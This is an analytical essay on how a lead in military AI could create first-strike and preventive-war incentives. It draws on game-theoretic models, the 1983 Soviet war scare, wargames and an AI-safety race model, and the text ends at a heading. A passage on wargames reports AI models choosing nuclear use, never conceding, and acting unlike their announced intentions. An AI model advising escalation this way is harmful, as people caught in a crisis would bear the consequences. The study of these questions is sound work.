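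In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), Daniel Ellsberg derived the same threshold, which he called the "critical risk", and applied it to a proposal to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of the missiles, so they would add little to Moscow's losses if it struck first, but they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. In the example, *F* might fall only from −40 to −42 while *S* fell from −100 to −160, giving a threshold of about 26 per cent. Moscow would also have more reason to expect an attack, because the missiles would be far more useful to Washington in a first strike than in retaliation.

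Ellsberg preferred submarines, mobile or hardened missiles and bombers kept in the air, because these make attacking the United States worse for the Soviet Union without making an American attack much more effective. If the Soviet Union valued striking first (*F*) at −90, being struck first (*S*) at −100 and no war at 0, it would strike only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that an attack was coming.

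Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's, which Schelling called a "multiplier" effect. Suppose each government sees a 10 per cent chance that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and every ten points of perceived risk make a government five points more likely to attack. The perceived risk then rises from 10 per cent to 15, then 17.5, and settles at 20. If every ten points add eight instead of five, it settles at 50 per cent, above both thresholds in the first example.

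Theorists disagree about whether rational leaders who prefer peace would attack for fear of being attacked first. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thought it far-fetched that two such governments could not settle the matter by talking. But in the model in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (2008), each side has accurate but private information about how much peace is worth, so neither can be certain what the other has concluded. Even when that uncertainty is tiny, peace breaks down if being attacked first is bad enough.

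In Fearon's own account, preemptive war can occur without any misunderstanding. Suppose state A wins a war 70 per cent of the time if it attacks first and 40 per cent of the time if its rival does, and each side's losses from fighting equal a tenth of the value of what is in dispute. A will attack unless it gets at least 60 per cent of the stakes in peacetime, and its rival will attack unless it gets at least 50 per cent. These demands total 110 per cent, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. The same is true whenever the advantage of going first (here 30 points) exceeds the two sides' combined losses (here 20 points). Fearon considered such extreme cases implausible, and expected first-strike advantages to do harm mainly by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would accept.

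### Preventive war and the speed of a power shift

A state that starts a preventive war fears having to bargain later from a weaker position. The rising state could promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could enforce that promise. Theorists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power make this problem dangerous.

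An example based on Fearon's model shows why both size and speed matter. Suppose a disputed territory is worth 1 a year to whoever holds it, and each year counts for 90 per cent of the year before, so holding it forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war now, and the war would do it damage worth 1. Attacking is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1, or 5.

Next year the declining state's chance of winning will be only 20 per cent. A war would then be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to it, so the rising state would have no reason to concede more than that. The most the rising state can offer to keep the peace this year is the whole territory for the year, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the declining state, which attacks because war this year is worth more.

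If its chance falls by only 4 points a year, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4.6, or about 5.1, and it holds off. Ten such years would bring its chance down to the same 20 per cent without making an attack worthwhile in any of them. In general, the declining state attacks when

*p*₁*V* − *c* > 1 + *d*(*p*₂*V* − *c*)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are its chances of winning this year and next, *V* is the value of holding the territory forever, *c* is the cost of war and *d* is the weight it gives to next year. With these numbers, it attacks if its chance will fall below about 54 per cent within a year.

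Powell sees preemption as the same problem over a shorter period, because a state that could strike first loses that advantage if it waits. He also describes how the cost of staying armed can separately motivate war, since a state that would have to spend heavily forever to deter its rival may prefer a war that could remove the threat. An AI competition in which equipment becomes obsolete every few months could raise that cost.

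Ordinary improvements in military AI probably resemble the fall of 4 points a year, because militaries take years to turn a new model into a working system. AI that rapidly improved itself could produce a sudden shift instead. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to this case and argues that the approach of superintelligence would bring a significant risk of war.

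Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win the AI race. Washington would guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs, and Beijing would accept limits on the technology. He hopes this would avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage. But by then the United States would have overwhelming power and could break its guarantee. The commitment problem would therefore be at its worst, giving Beijing a reason to act before the offer came.

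The leader can have a preventive motive too. Karl Mueller, in the AGI collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a state with the first advanced AI might attack to stop others from catching up. He also suggests that China might not attack a leading United States, because Chinese leaders may expect to copy American work and put it to better use, and so want American research to continue so that their spies could steal it.

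### Forces that depend on a network

The balance of power can also shift suddenly in the first hour of a war. In *The capability/vulnerability paradox and military revolutions* (2019), the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argues that the technologies that make a military stronger can also make it dependent on something an enemy can attack, such as a network. Both sides then have a reason to strike first, because such a military is weaker once its network has been hit.

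Suppose an American force can sink 50 Chinese ships on the first day of a war if its network works, but only 10 if China has already disabled the network. An older force that relied less on networks could have sunk 20 regardless of who struck first. The new force is stronger when its network works, but its commanders can now sink 40 more ships by striking before China disables it. Chinese commanders can save those 40 ships by attacking the network first.

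The incentive to strike first is a serious problem for a lead built on battle management systems, since Chinese doctrine already recommends paralysing an opponent's command system. It becomes more dangerous if the same satellites and communications also serve nuclear forces. Horowitz warns that this overlap could put nuclear command at risk even in a conventional war. For example, if China attacked a satellite to save its landing fleet, American leaders might fear that it was preparing a nuclear strike.

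In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon describes an effect that can discourage a first strike. A military that suspects hackers have penetrated its systems cannot be sure that any complicated operation will work, including a surprise attack. This doubt may make both sides slightly more cautious if they share it. But a side has a much stronger reason to attack if it alone can find the intruders in its own network while disabling its opponent's network.

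Backup communication links and units that can fight without headquarters would reduce the gain from striking first. Autonomous weapons would help too, because they can keep working after the network fails. But to get that protection, commanders would have to let these weapons choose targets when nobody could correct them.

### Finding launchers and submarines

Fear of a first strike is greatest when nuclear forces are at risk. A government that hides its missiles on trucks and submarines relies on its opponent being unable to find them all at once. AI could help the opponent search for them. Drones could watch the roads for long periods while software combined their pictures with other intelligence. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. The US Office of Naval Research has sought to build ocean datasets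 and train software to outperform people at tracking.

An attacker that finds a mobile launcher still has to hit it. If a missile takes 20 minutes to arrive and the launcher can drive at 50 kilometres an hour, the launcher could by then be anywhere within about 17 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of nearly 900 square kilometres. The attacker must keep watching the launcher and send corrections to the missile in flight, as Assault Breaker's designers tried to do with tanks. It must also succeed against every other launcher at the same time. Undersea searches are difficult too, because underwater drones have small batteries and communicate poorly. Horowitz judges that watching even known passages would take a very large number of sensors.

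Fearon adds that the defender would respond, for example by adding decoys, choosing routes at random, keeping bombers in the air, disconnecting command computers from outside networks and hiding spare weapons. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, they could move to large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. If the attacker relied on missile defence to stop the few missiles that survived its strike, the defender could use weapons that manoeuvre in flight or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country.

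Above all, nobody could rehearse the attack. If an attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, its chance of destroying all of them would be only about 13 per cent. Real failures would not be independent, since one bad assumption about decoys could make every shot fail. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI system could give leaders a reliable estimate of success.

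This is a strong argument against a planned attack in calm times, but a weaker one against an attack driven by fear. A defender cannot rehearse the attack either, so it cannot confirm that its forces would survive. Its countermeasures may also take years, and it knows that its opponent is improving in the meantime. Fearon himself thinks the more likely danger is mutual fear in an intense crisis, and he accepts that some countermeasures would bring risks. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire.

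Horowitz argues that a government that doubts its second-strike forces could retaliate may accept an unreliable AI system because it seems better than losing its deterrent. It might use AI to detect missile launches, though developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks. It might also put nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or bombers that could stay away from their bases for months.

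Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to feel this temptation more than the United States does. Russia is harder to explain, because it has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, despite having a huge arsenal. Horowitz points to Russia's weaker conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. Fearon links Poseidon to Russian worries about American missile defences, which fits Horowitz's theory better than Horowitz's own explanation does. The case suggests that a state may doubt its deterrent even when outsiders consider it secure, though one case cannot confirm the theory.

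If Horowitz is right, an American lead could make nuclear accidents more likely without making an American attack any more likely to succeed. The United States would then benefit if its rivals were confident in their own deterrents.

### Speed and delegation

Fast conventional war can create the same pressure even if neither side is searching for the other's nuclear weapons. Leaders who expect to lose a battle within hours may fear being killed or cut off before they can decide anything. They might adopt launch on warning (firing before incoming missiles land) or pre-delegation (letting lower commanders fire without a new order).

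The first-strike threshold shows why launch on warning is dangerous. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm one day in a thousand. In quiet times, when the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm raises that chance to only about 0.1 per cent. In a crisis, when leaders put the daily chance at one in 2,500, the same alarm raises it to about 28 per cent. A government with a threshold of 40 per cent would wait for more evidence, while one with a threshold of 25 per cent would strike.

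Officers can sometimes recognise a false alarm, as a Soviet officer did in 1983, but they need time and a willingness to doubt the warning system. A system that launched automatically would remove that check. Pre-delegating launch authority leaves the decision to people but increases the number who could fire by mistake. If 20 commanders each have a 1 per cent chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent.

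Delegation is destabilising in some ways, but it also gives a rival less to gain from a surprise attack on a country's leaders if the rival knows that local commanders would retaliate anyway.

Horowitz also gives reasons to expect restraint. Leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and militaries want weapons that work. Software that recognised a launch sooner could give leaders more minutes to think, but how they use them depends on their forces. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, wanted forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". A government with such forces can use faster warning to check whether an alarm is real, while one with exposed missiles may use it to fire sooner.

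### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some writers want to use the fear of preventive attack to discourage racing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any country's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference with model training, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would make such a bid.

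The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the threat works differently. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can recognise, whereas sabotage would have to happen while a rival was still doing research, before it gained its advantage. Each government would therefore have to judge how close the other was to success, which is hard when progress may depend on a new training method that satellites cannot detect. A government might attack a harmless project on suspicion, or wait for proof until it was too late to stop the rival.

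Sabotage might also achieve too little. If the United States is six months ahead and a cyberattack delays its project by four months, it is still two months ahead, and American retaliation could restore the original gap. Bombing would do more damage but could start a war between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country taking that risk to stop "ostensibly harmless activity", especially while many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction. They acknowledge that leaders might be more willing to take it if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

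Mueller's essay for Kreps and colleagues raises problems of credibility and attribution. A country can threaten punishment for an air raid, but after a cyberattack it may not know whom to punish, or even whether it was attacked. Explicit red lines make threats clearer, but they also let a rival work out how far it can go. Mueller adds that a country losing the race might accept retaliation against its own AI projects, because those are worth less than the rival projects it destroys.

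The proposal works only if both countries' projects stay vulnerable, because the threat of sabotage can't deter a country whose project nobody can damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept this and would even build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. But this vulnerability also gives each country a reason to strike first, since it may cripple its rival before the rival can respond. The threat of sabotage could still discourage a slow and obvious bid for dominance. It would be least reliable in a fast, secret race, when each government would have the strongest reason to act early.

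### Defending an island and disarming an opponent

The weaker side's fear and the stronger side's temptation need not rise together. They depend on what the lead allows a state to do.

| What the lead makes possible | Weaker side's fear | Stronger side's temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Sinking a landing fleet | Losing the island for good | Small, if its own weapons can survive an attack |
| Disabling a command network | Losing the ability to fight in the first hours | Large once war seems likely |
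| Destroying nuclear forces | Losing its deterrent | Small in calm times, larger in a crisis |
| Building far superior AI first | Permanent subordination | Stopping others from catching up |

Chassang and Padro i Miquel offer supporters of overmatch some encouragement. They distinguish the predatory motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, from the preemptive motive, the gain from attacking one that is about to attack. Suppose two equal states would each lose 40 by attacking a peaceful rival but save 50 by attacking, rather than waiting, when the rival is about to attack. In their model, peace lasts only if the product of the two states' losses exceeds the product of their savings. Here peace fails because 1,600 is less than 2,500.

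Suppose one state is much stronger. It would lose only 20 by attacking a peaceful rival, but because it has little to fear, moving first would save it only 10. The weaker state would lose 100 by attacking a peaceful rival, and because it would be beaten either way, moving first would save it only 5. Peace holds easily, because the product of the two losses (20 × 100 = 2,000) is far larger than the product of the two savings (10 × 5 = 50). But if the stronger state could gain by disarming its rival, it would attack even a peaceful one. Chassang and Padro i Miquel therefore favour "restrained superiority", in which the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make an attack on it unattractive.

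An American lead that let the United States sink a landing fleet but left China's nuclear forces alone might fit that description. The peaceful result also depends on the weaker side gaining little by striking first. If China could cripple American forces by hitting their network or a few crowded bases, its saving from striking first might be 60 instead of 5. With everything else the same, the margin for peace would shrink from 2,000 against 50 to 2,000 against 600. Fearon proposes protecting conventional missiles in the same way as nuclear ones, by dispersing them on trucks, submarines and bombers.

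The choice of targets also affects the risk of escalation. Missiles can counter an invasion of Taiwan by hitting ships in the strait. Hitting radars and headquarters on the Chinese mainland may stop it more quickly, but Chinese leaders could mistake the attack for the start of an attempt to disarm them. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models this trade-off, in which conventional forces affect both the local balance and the risk of nuclear war. A commander who wanted only to defend the island might therefore do better to leave some useful targets on the mainland alone.

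## What war scares, past wars and wargames show about striking first

The theory of first strikes needs testing against cases where governments feared one, and the best-documented is the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. Soviet leaders claimed, in secret meetings as well as in public, that the United States was seeking superiority so it could strike first.

### Operation RYAN

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced Operation RYAN to a closed meeting of KGB officers. The name is from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a study for the CIA, Andropov told the officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, would look for the preparations.

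Soviet intelligence officers abroad had to watch for steps a government might take before starting a nuclear war. In February 1983 Moscow sent its London station a list of 20 tasks, such as checking blood bank stocks and observing the places where officials would make nuclear decisions. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer trace the list's growth in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, using the files of the Stasi, East Germany's security service. By 1986 the list had 292 indicators, including some about the White House car park.

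A list of 292 indicators will produce warnings in peacetime. If each indicator looked unusual by chance in one fortnight out of 20, about 15 would look unusual in an ordinary fortnight. The Stasi files do not show that the KGB ranked the indicators or decided how many would amount to a warning.

Moscow's reporting rules made false warnings more likely. London and other stations had to report every two weeks, even when they had learned nothing new. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, described a "vicious circle" in which officers reported alarming signs they did not believe in, and headquarters became alarmed and demanded more. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, gives a similar account. Two London officers told their chief that Moscow was wrong about an American attack, and thought their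 station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

The KGB also tried to measure American superiority with a computer model. By the Board's account, the model combined 40,000 weighted pieces of data on the kinds of military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. It scored Soviet power against an American level fixed at 100. The specialists considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40, and by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. They assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority.

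A partly censored passage mentions a Soviet preemptive attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had made plans based on the model. That was fortunate, because the model had so many weights that analysts could probably have moved the score by five points just by choosing different ones.

### The September alarm and Able Archer

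On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, later told the Stasi that Soviet authorities had been certain it was a reconnaissance flight.

On 26 September the Soviet early-warning satellites reported five American Minuteman missiles in flight, according to Live Science's *Able Archer*. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the warning was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He did not report an attack, but accounts differ on what he did instead. Horowitz writes that he reported a malfunction, while according to The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, he kept the warning from his superiors.

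The satellites had achieved full coverage of the American missile fields only that year. They gave Moscow about 30 minutes' warning of an attack by land-based missiles, compared with about 13 from the older radars. But this precaution against surprise attack also created a new way to start a war by mistake. The warning went no further than Petrov, so the episode cannot show how Andropov, then the Soviet leader, would have responded.

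Able Archer, held from 7 to 11 November 1983, was NATO's annual exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. In that year's scenario, Soviet troops had invaded West Germany, and NATO resorted to nuclear strikes when it could not stop them. Most of the exercise took place on paper and over the radio. But NATO was testing new release procedures, its simulated forces moved through every stage of alert, and some American crews taxied real aircraft out of their hangars with dummy warheads.

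The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Moscow also told its KGB stations in Western Europe to report on the alert status of American bases. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and decided not to raise American readiness to match it. The Board judged that the officers in charge had acted correctly, but "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

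### How close was it?

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed, after reading hundreds of documents and holding more than 75 interviews. It found that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American attack, and that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive (2015), a research group that spent 12 years getting the Board's report released, called the report proof that the scare was real. However, the Board's interviews were with American and British officials, and it recommended that the government question Soviet officials next.

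The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, used the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found no sign that anyone had considered a preemptive strike. Warsaw Pact defence ministers who met that November worried about the West pulling ahead but did not discuss a surprise attack. In their memoirs, Soviet officials describe the downing of the airliner as the dangerous episode of 1983 and do not mention Able Archer. Miles traces most of the evidence for a near-war to Gordievsky, who told the story in four books but also said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the warning system seriously.

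Miles and the Board disagree about whether RYAN's computer model was in use by 1983. The Board believed that the model had been running since 1979 and that the Politburo received its results every month. Miles describes RYAN in 1983 as a research project, and quotes Kryuchkov telling the Stasi a month before Able Archer that "central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Part of the conflict disappears if officers abroad were already sending reports while scientists were still working out how a computer could combine them. The monthly results are harder to reconcile with Miles's account, and the KGB archives that might settle the matter are closed.

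Miles has the better evidence on whether Moscow came close to attacking, because he read what officials on the Soviet side wrote at the time. His finding is not conclusive, though, because Moscow's allies may not have known what Soviet commanders were planning. Fischer, who had argued in 1997 that the fear was genuine, later wrote in his essay for Schaefer and colleagues that Gordievsky's cables had "mesmerized" him. He still thought the fear of war had been real, "even if the threat of war was not".

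Andropov may have feared defeat without a war. In 1981, the year he warned KGB officers of a surprise attack, he privately told the head of the Stasi that the Americans were not willing to start a war. He thought they wanted superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". A leader who expects coercion has good reason to build weapons but little reason to attack first.

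American policymakers could not have determined in 1983 whether the Soviet fear was genuine or a bluff. The Board advised weighing the likelihood of each explanation against the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there was only a 20 per cent chance that the fear was genuine, that ignoring a genuine fear would do 100 units of harm, and that taking precautions against a false one would do 5. The expected harm is then 20 units from ignoring the fear and 4 from taking precautions. Changing a military exercise can therefore make sense even if the rival is probably bluffing.

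### What the fear did to Soviet forces

The Board lists several changes in how the Soviet Union kept its nuclear forces. The evidence for these changes is stronger than the evidence that the Soviets nearly used those forces.

| Soviet forces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time for missile submarines on duty to launch | Up to 4 hours, before 1980 | 20 minutes, by 1985 at the latest |
| Time to bring tactical missile brigades to full readiness | A day or more, late 1970s | 8 hours, 1983 |
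| Authority to take the Warsaw Pact to war | After consulting allies | Moscow alone, from 1981 |

In January 1983 the Soviet military created an alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress, and its bomber crews practised taking off on warning.

Some of these changes made a first strike less necessary. A submarine that can fire within 20 minutes is harder to destroy in port, and crews can turn a bomber round if the warning proves false. But shorter preparation times leave fewer chances to catch a mistake. The Soviet Union did not let military commanders launch nuclear weapons on their own authority, which would have been the most dangerous step. At most three political leaders could order their use, although the Board suspected Marshal Ogarkov wanted some of that power for the General Staff.

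The American technical lead was one cause of these changes. Soviet leaders knew from a spy ring in the US Navy how well the Americans could track their submarines. In Miles's sources, Warsaw Pact analysts worried that two accurate new American missiles, the MX and the Trident D-5, would destroy most Soviet forces and that missile defences would stop the rest. Some of their fears were exaggerated. Warsaw Pact sources put the Pershing II missile's range at 2,500 kilometres, enough to reach the Moscow area from West Germany, but its real range was 1,800.

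Brendan Green and Austin Long (2017), in *The MAD Who Wasn't There*, argue that Soviet leaders considered the nuclear balance unstable because they thought American advances in counterforce could take away their ability to retaliate. The Soviets spent heavily to prevent this. The argument challenges the common view that large arsenals had made such advances irrelevant.

The Board's figures help explain the Soviet attitude. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still be enough to destroy the United States as a functioning country. An American could therefore consider the Soviet deterrent secure while Soviet planners believed a surprise attack would lose them the war.

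Soviet fear had causes besides technology. Soviet commanders remembered Germany's surprise attack of 1941, and Fischer found that the United States had been sending ships and aircraft on deliberately unsettling operations close to Soviet territory. Nobody can tell how much of the fear would have remained if the United States had built the same weapons but behaved less provocatively.

### How often fear starts a war

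Preemptive wars are rare. Dan Reiter (1995), in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, examined the 67 wars between states since 1816 in the standard dataset and classified three as preemptive, or about 4 per cent:

- **The First World War**, in which the great powers feared that a rival would mobilise and attack first.
- **China's entry into the Korean War in 1950**, as American-led forces approached its border.
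- **The Six-Day War of 1967**, when Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground after Egypt had moved troops into Sinai.

Reiter found motives besides preemption in all three wars. He argues that preemption is rare mainly because it is politically damaging. A state that shoots first looks like the aggressor and may lose its allies, and it gives up any chance that the crisis will end peacefully. In October 1973 Israel had several hours' warning of the Egyptian and Syrian attack but did not strike first, partly because it would need American support afterwards.

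Preemption started only a small share of past wars, but this does not show that the risk in a crisis is small, because Reiter counted only wars and left out crises that ended peacefully. If each severe crisis between nuclear powers carried only a 1 per cent chance of preemption, the chance of at least one preemptive attack in ten crises would be nearly 10 per cent. His cases also come from a time when a surprise attack took days to prepare and seldom decided a war by itself.

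Preventive motives have probably caused more wars, though scholars disagree about how many because leaders usually have several reasons to fight. Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that the state that starts a major war is typically a strong one that expects to decline. Japan in 1941 was weaker than the United States overall but fairly strong in the Pacific. In 1940 Congress had voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 per cent, and Japanese admirals could calculate when the new ships would arrive. An American oil embargo in the summer of 1941 gave them even less time to act. But Japan was already fighting to conquer China, so fear of decline explains the timing of its attack better than its aims.

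The stronger side has been tempted to strike first too. In *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy*, Marc Trachtenberg (2007) shows that American leaders took preventive war more seriously during the early Cold War than most historians had assumed. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, and asked whether the Soviet Union might help. The Soviets showed no interest, the Johnson administration decided against acting alone, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

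### Games with people

Past cases did not involve military AI, so researchers have turned to wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, includes a wargame about a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also warned that machines might miss signals meant to calm a crisis. A single game can show how unintended escalation could happen, but not how often it would.

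Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a much larger experiment for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), in which 580 people played out a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system had a cyber weakness, and some had a way to hack the enemy's. Teams worried about their own weakness did not rush to use nuclear weapons, although some delegated or automated more decisions. Teams with a cyber weapon were the greater danger, because their confidence in it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's forces. If governments behave the same way, overconfidence in an AI-driven lead may be a bigger problem than fear of a rival's lead.

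### Games with AI models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more violent one without telling the opponent.

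Each model commanded 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself. Payne's percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, but these included alerts and posturing as well as the use of nuclear weapons.

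Threats seldom led the opponent to de-escalate; it did so after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often in games with a deadline. It used them as one of the six sides it played in open-ended games and as all eight it played in games with a time limit. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so time pressure may not be the whole explanation.

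In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o mini 64,000 times whether to order a military intervention, on a scale from 0 to 100, while varying seven facts about the situation. The average answer was about 35. A closing window of opportunity made no significant difference in most scenarios, while a high chance of victory added about 23 points and strong public support about 26. This may differ from Payne's result because Payne's models had to play on until the deadline arrived, while Chupilkin's model only read one line about it. The models were also from different generations, and newer ones have since replaced them all.

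Neither experiment forecasts what governments would do. A model loses nothing in a nuclear war, and Payne's models were instructed to play leaders with particular temperaments in a contest that somebody had to win. Governments have been through many nuclear crises since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. The closest human comparison is *Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which put 214 national security experts and several language models through the same fictional US–China crisis. By Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was described.

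The experiments are more useful as warnings about relying on models for advice. A military staff might test a model on open-ended problems, find it cautious, and then consult it in the last hour before an ultimatum expires. GPT-5.2's record suggests that the earlier tests could be a very poor guide to the model's advice under that deadline.

### Fear, postures and attacks

Technical inferiority has produced fear. Even Miles, who rejects the claim that war nearly broke out, says Soviet officials were seriously worried about losing their ability to retaliate.

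It has also produced riskier postures, although Soviet leaders kept control of the decision to launch. Reacting faster was partly a sensible way to protect the deterrent, so a worried government will find it hard to give up.

The link to actual attacks is much weaker. No state has launched a nuclear strike to forestall one, and the conventional cases involved more than a technical gap. In 1950, when the United States had hundreds of nuclear weapons and China had none, China attacked a far better-equipped American army, but that army was approaching the Chinese border. Japan attacked under an oil embargo. An American lead in military AI is therefore most likely to provoke an attack when combined with another pressure that makes waiting intolerable, such as a blockade or strikes close to Chinese missile bases.

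## Whether competition lowers testing standards

Military competition can do harm even if nobody attacks. A government that fears falling behind may give its forces a weapon before it knows how the weapon fails, and its own soldiers may be the first to discover the failures. Theorists have studied this temptation mostly as a race between AI developers, but the Pentagon has provided a real case since May 2025.

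### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the resulting disaster harms every team.

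A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Overtaking is then worth just under *s* − *d* to the follower, since that is the chance that its own AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore overtakes when

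*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > *d*/*e*

The leader wants as much safety as possible without the follower overtaking it, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4, so its AI fails 60 per cent of the time. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6 instead, the follower could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.4, which is worth more to the follower than the 0.3 it would get by waiting. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

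This supports the claim that a wide lead gives a country time to be careful. But safety depends just as much on the enmity between the rivals, so a policy that doubles both the lead and the enmity leaves safety unchanged. This is a problem for a strategy of openly seeking dominance, which could increase enmity.

The effect of information is less intuitive. For two teams whose capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

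| What the teams know | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because no team can tell when cutting corners would win the race. Militaries usually know something about their own weapons, however, so the bottom two rows are the more realistic comparison. They show that the kind of openness Kreps proposes reduces the danger when enmity is moderate and makes no difference when it is extreme. Extra competitors increase the danger, because the team in second place is usually closer to the leader. With an enmity of 0.5 and every capability known, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent with two teams and 67 per cent with five.

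The model fits weapons imperfectly, since a faulty drone mostly harms the side that uses it. If the follower loses nothing when the leader's weapon fails, it gets 1 in that case, and waiting is worth *s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*), or 1 − *se*. The follower then overtakes only when *s* is above (1 + *d*)/(1 + *e*). With the same enmity of 0.5 and lead of 0.2, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8 instead of 0.4.

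The pressure to cut corners should therefore be weaker for ordinary weapons than for superintelligence, because a rival is happy to let the leader field a weapon that does not work. The original version fits better when a failure, such as a false warning of a nuclear attack, would hurt both sides.

### Later models and an experiment

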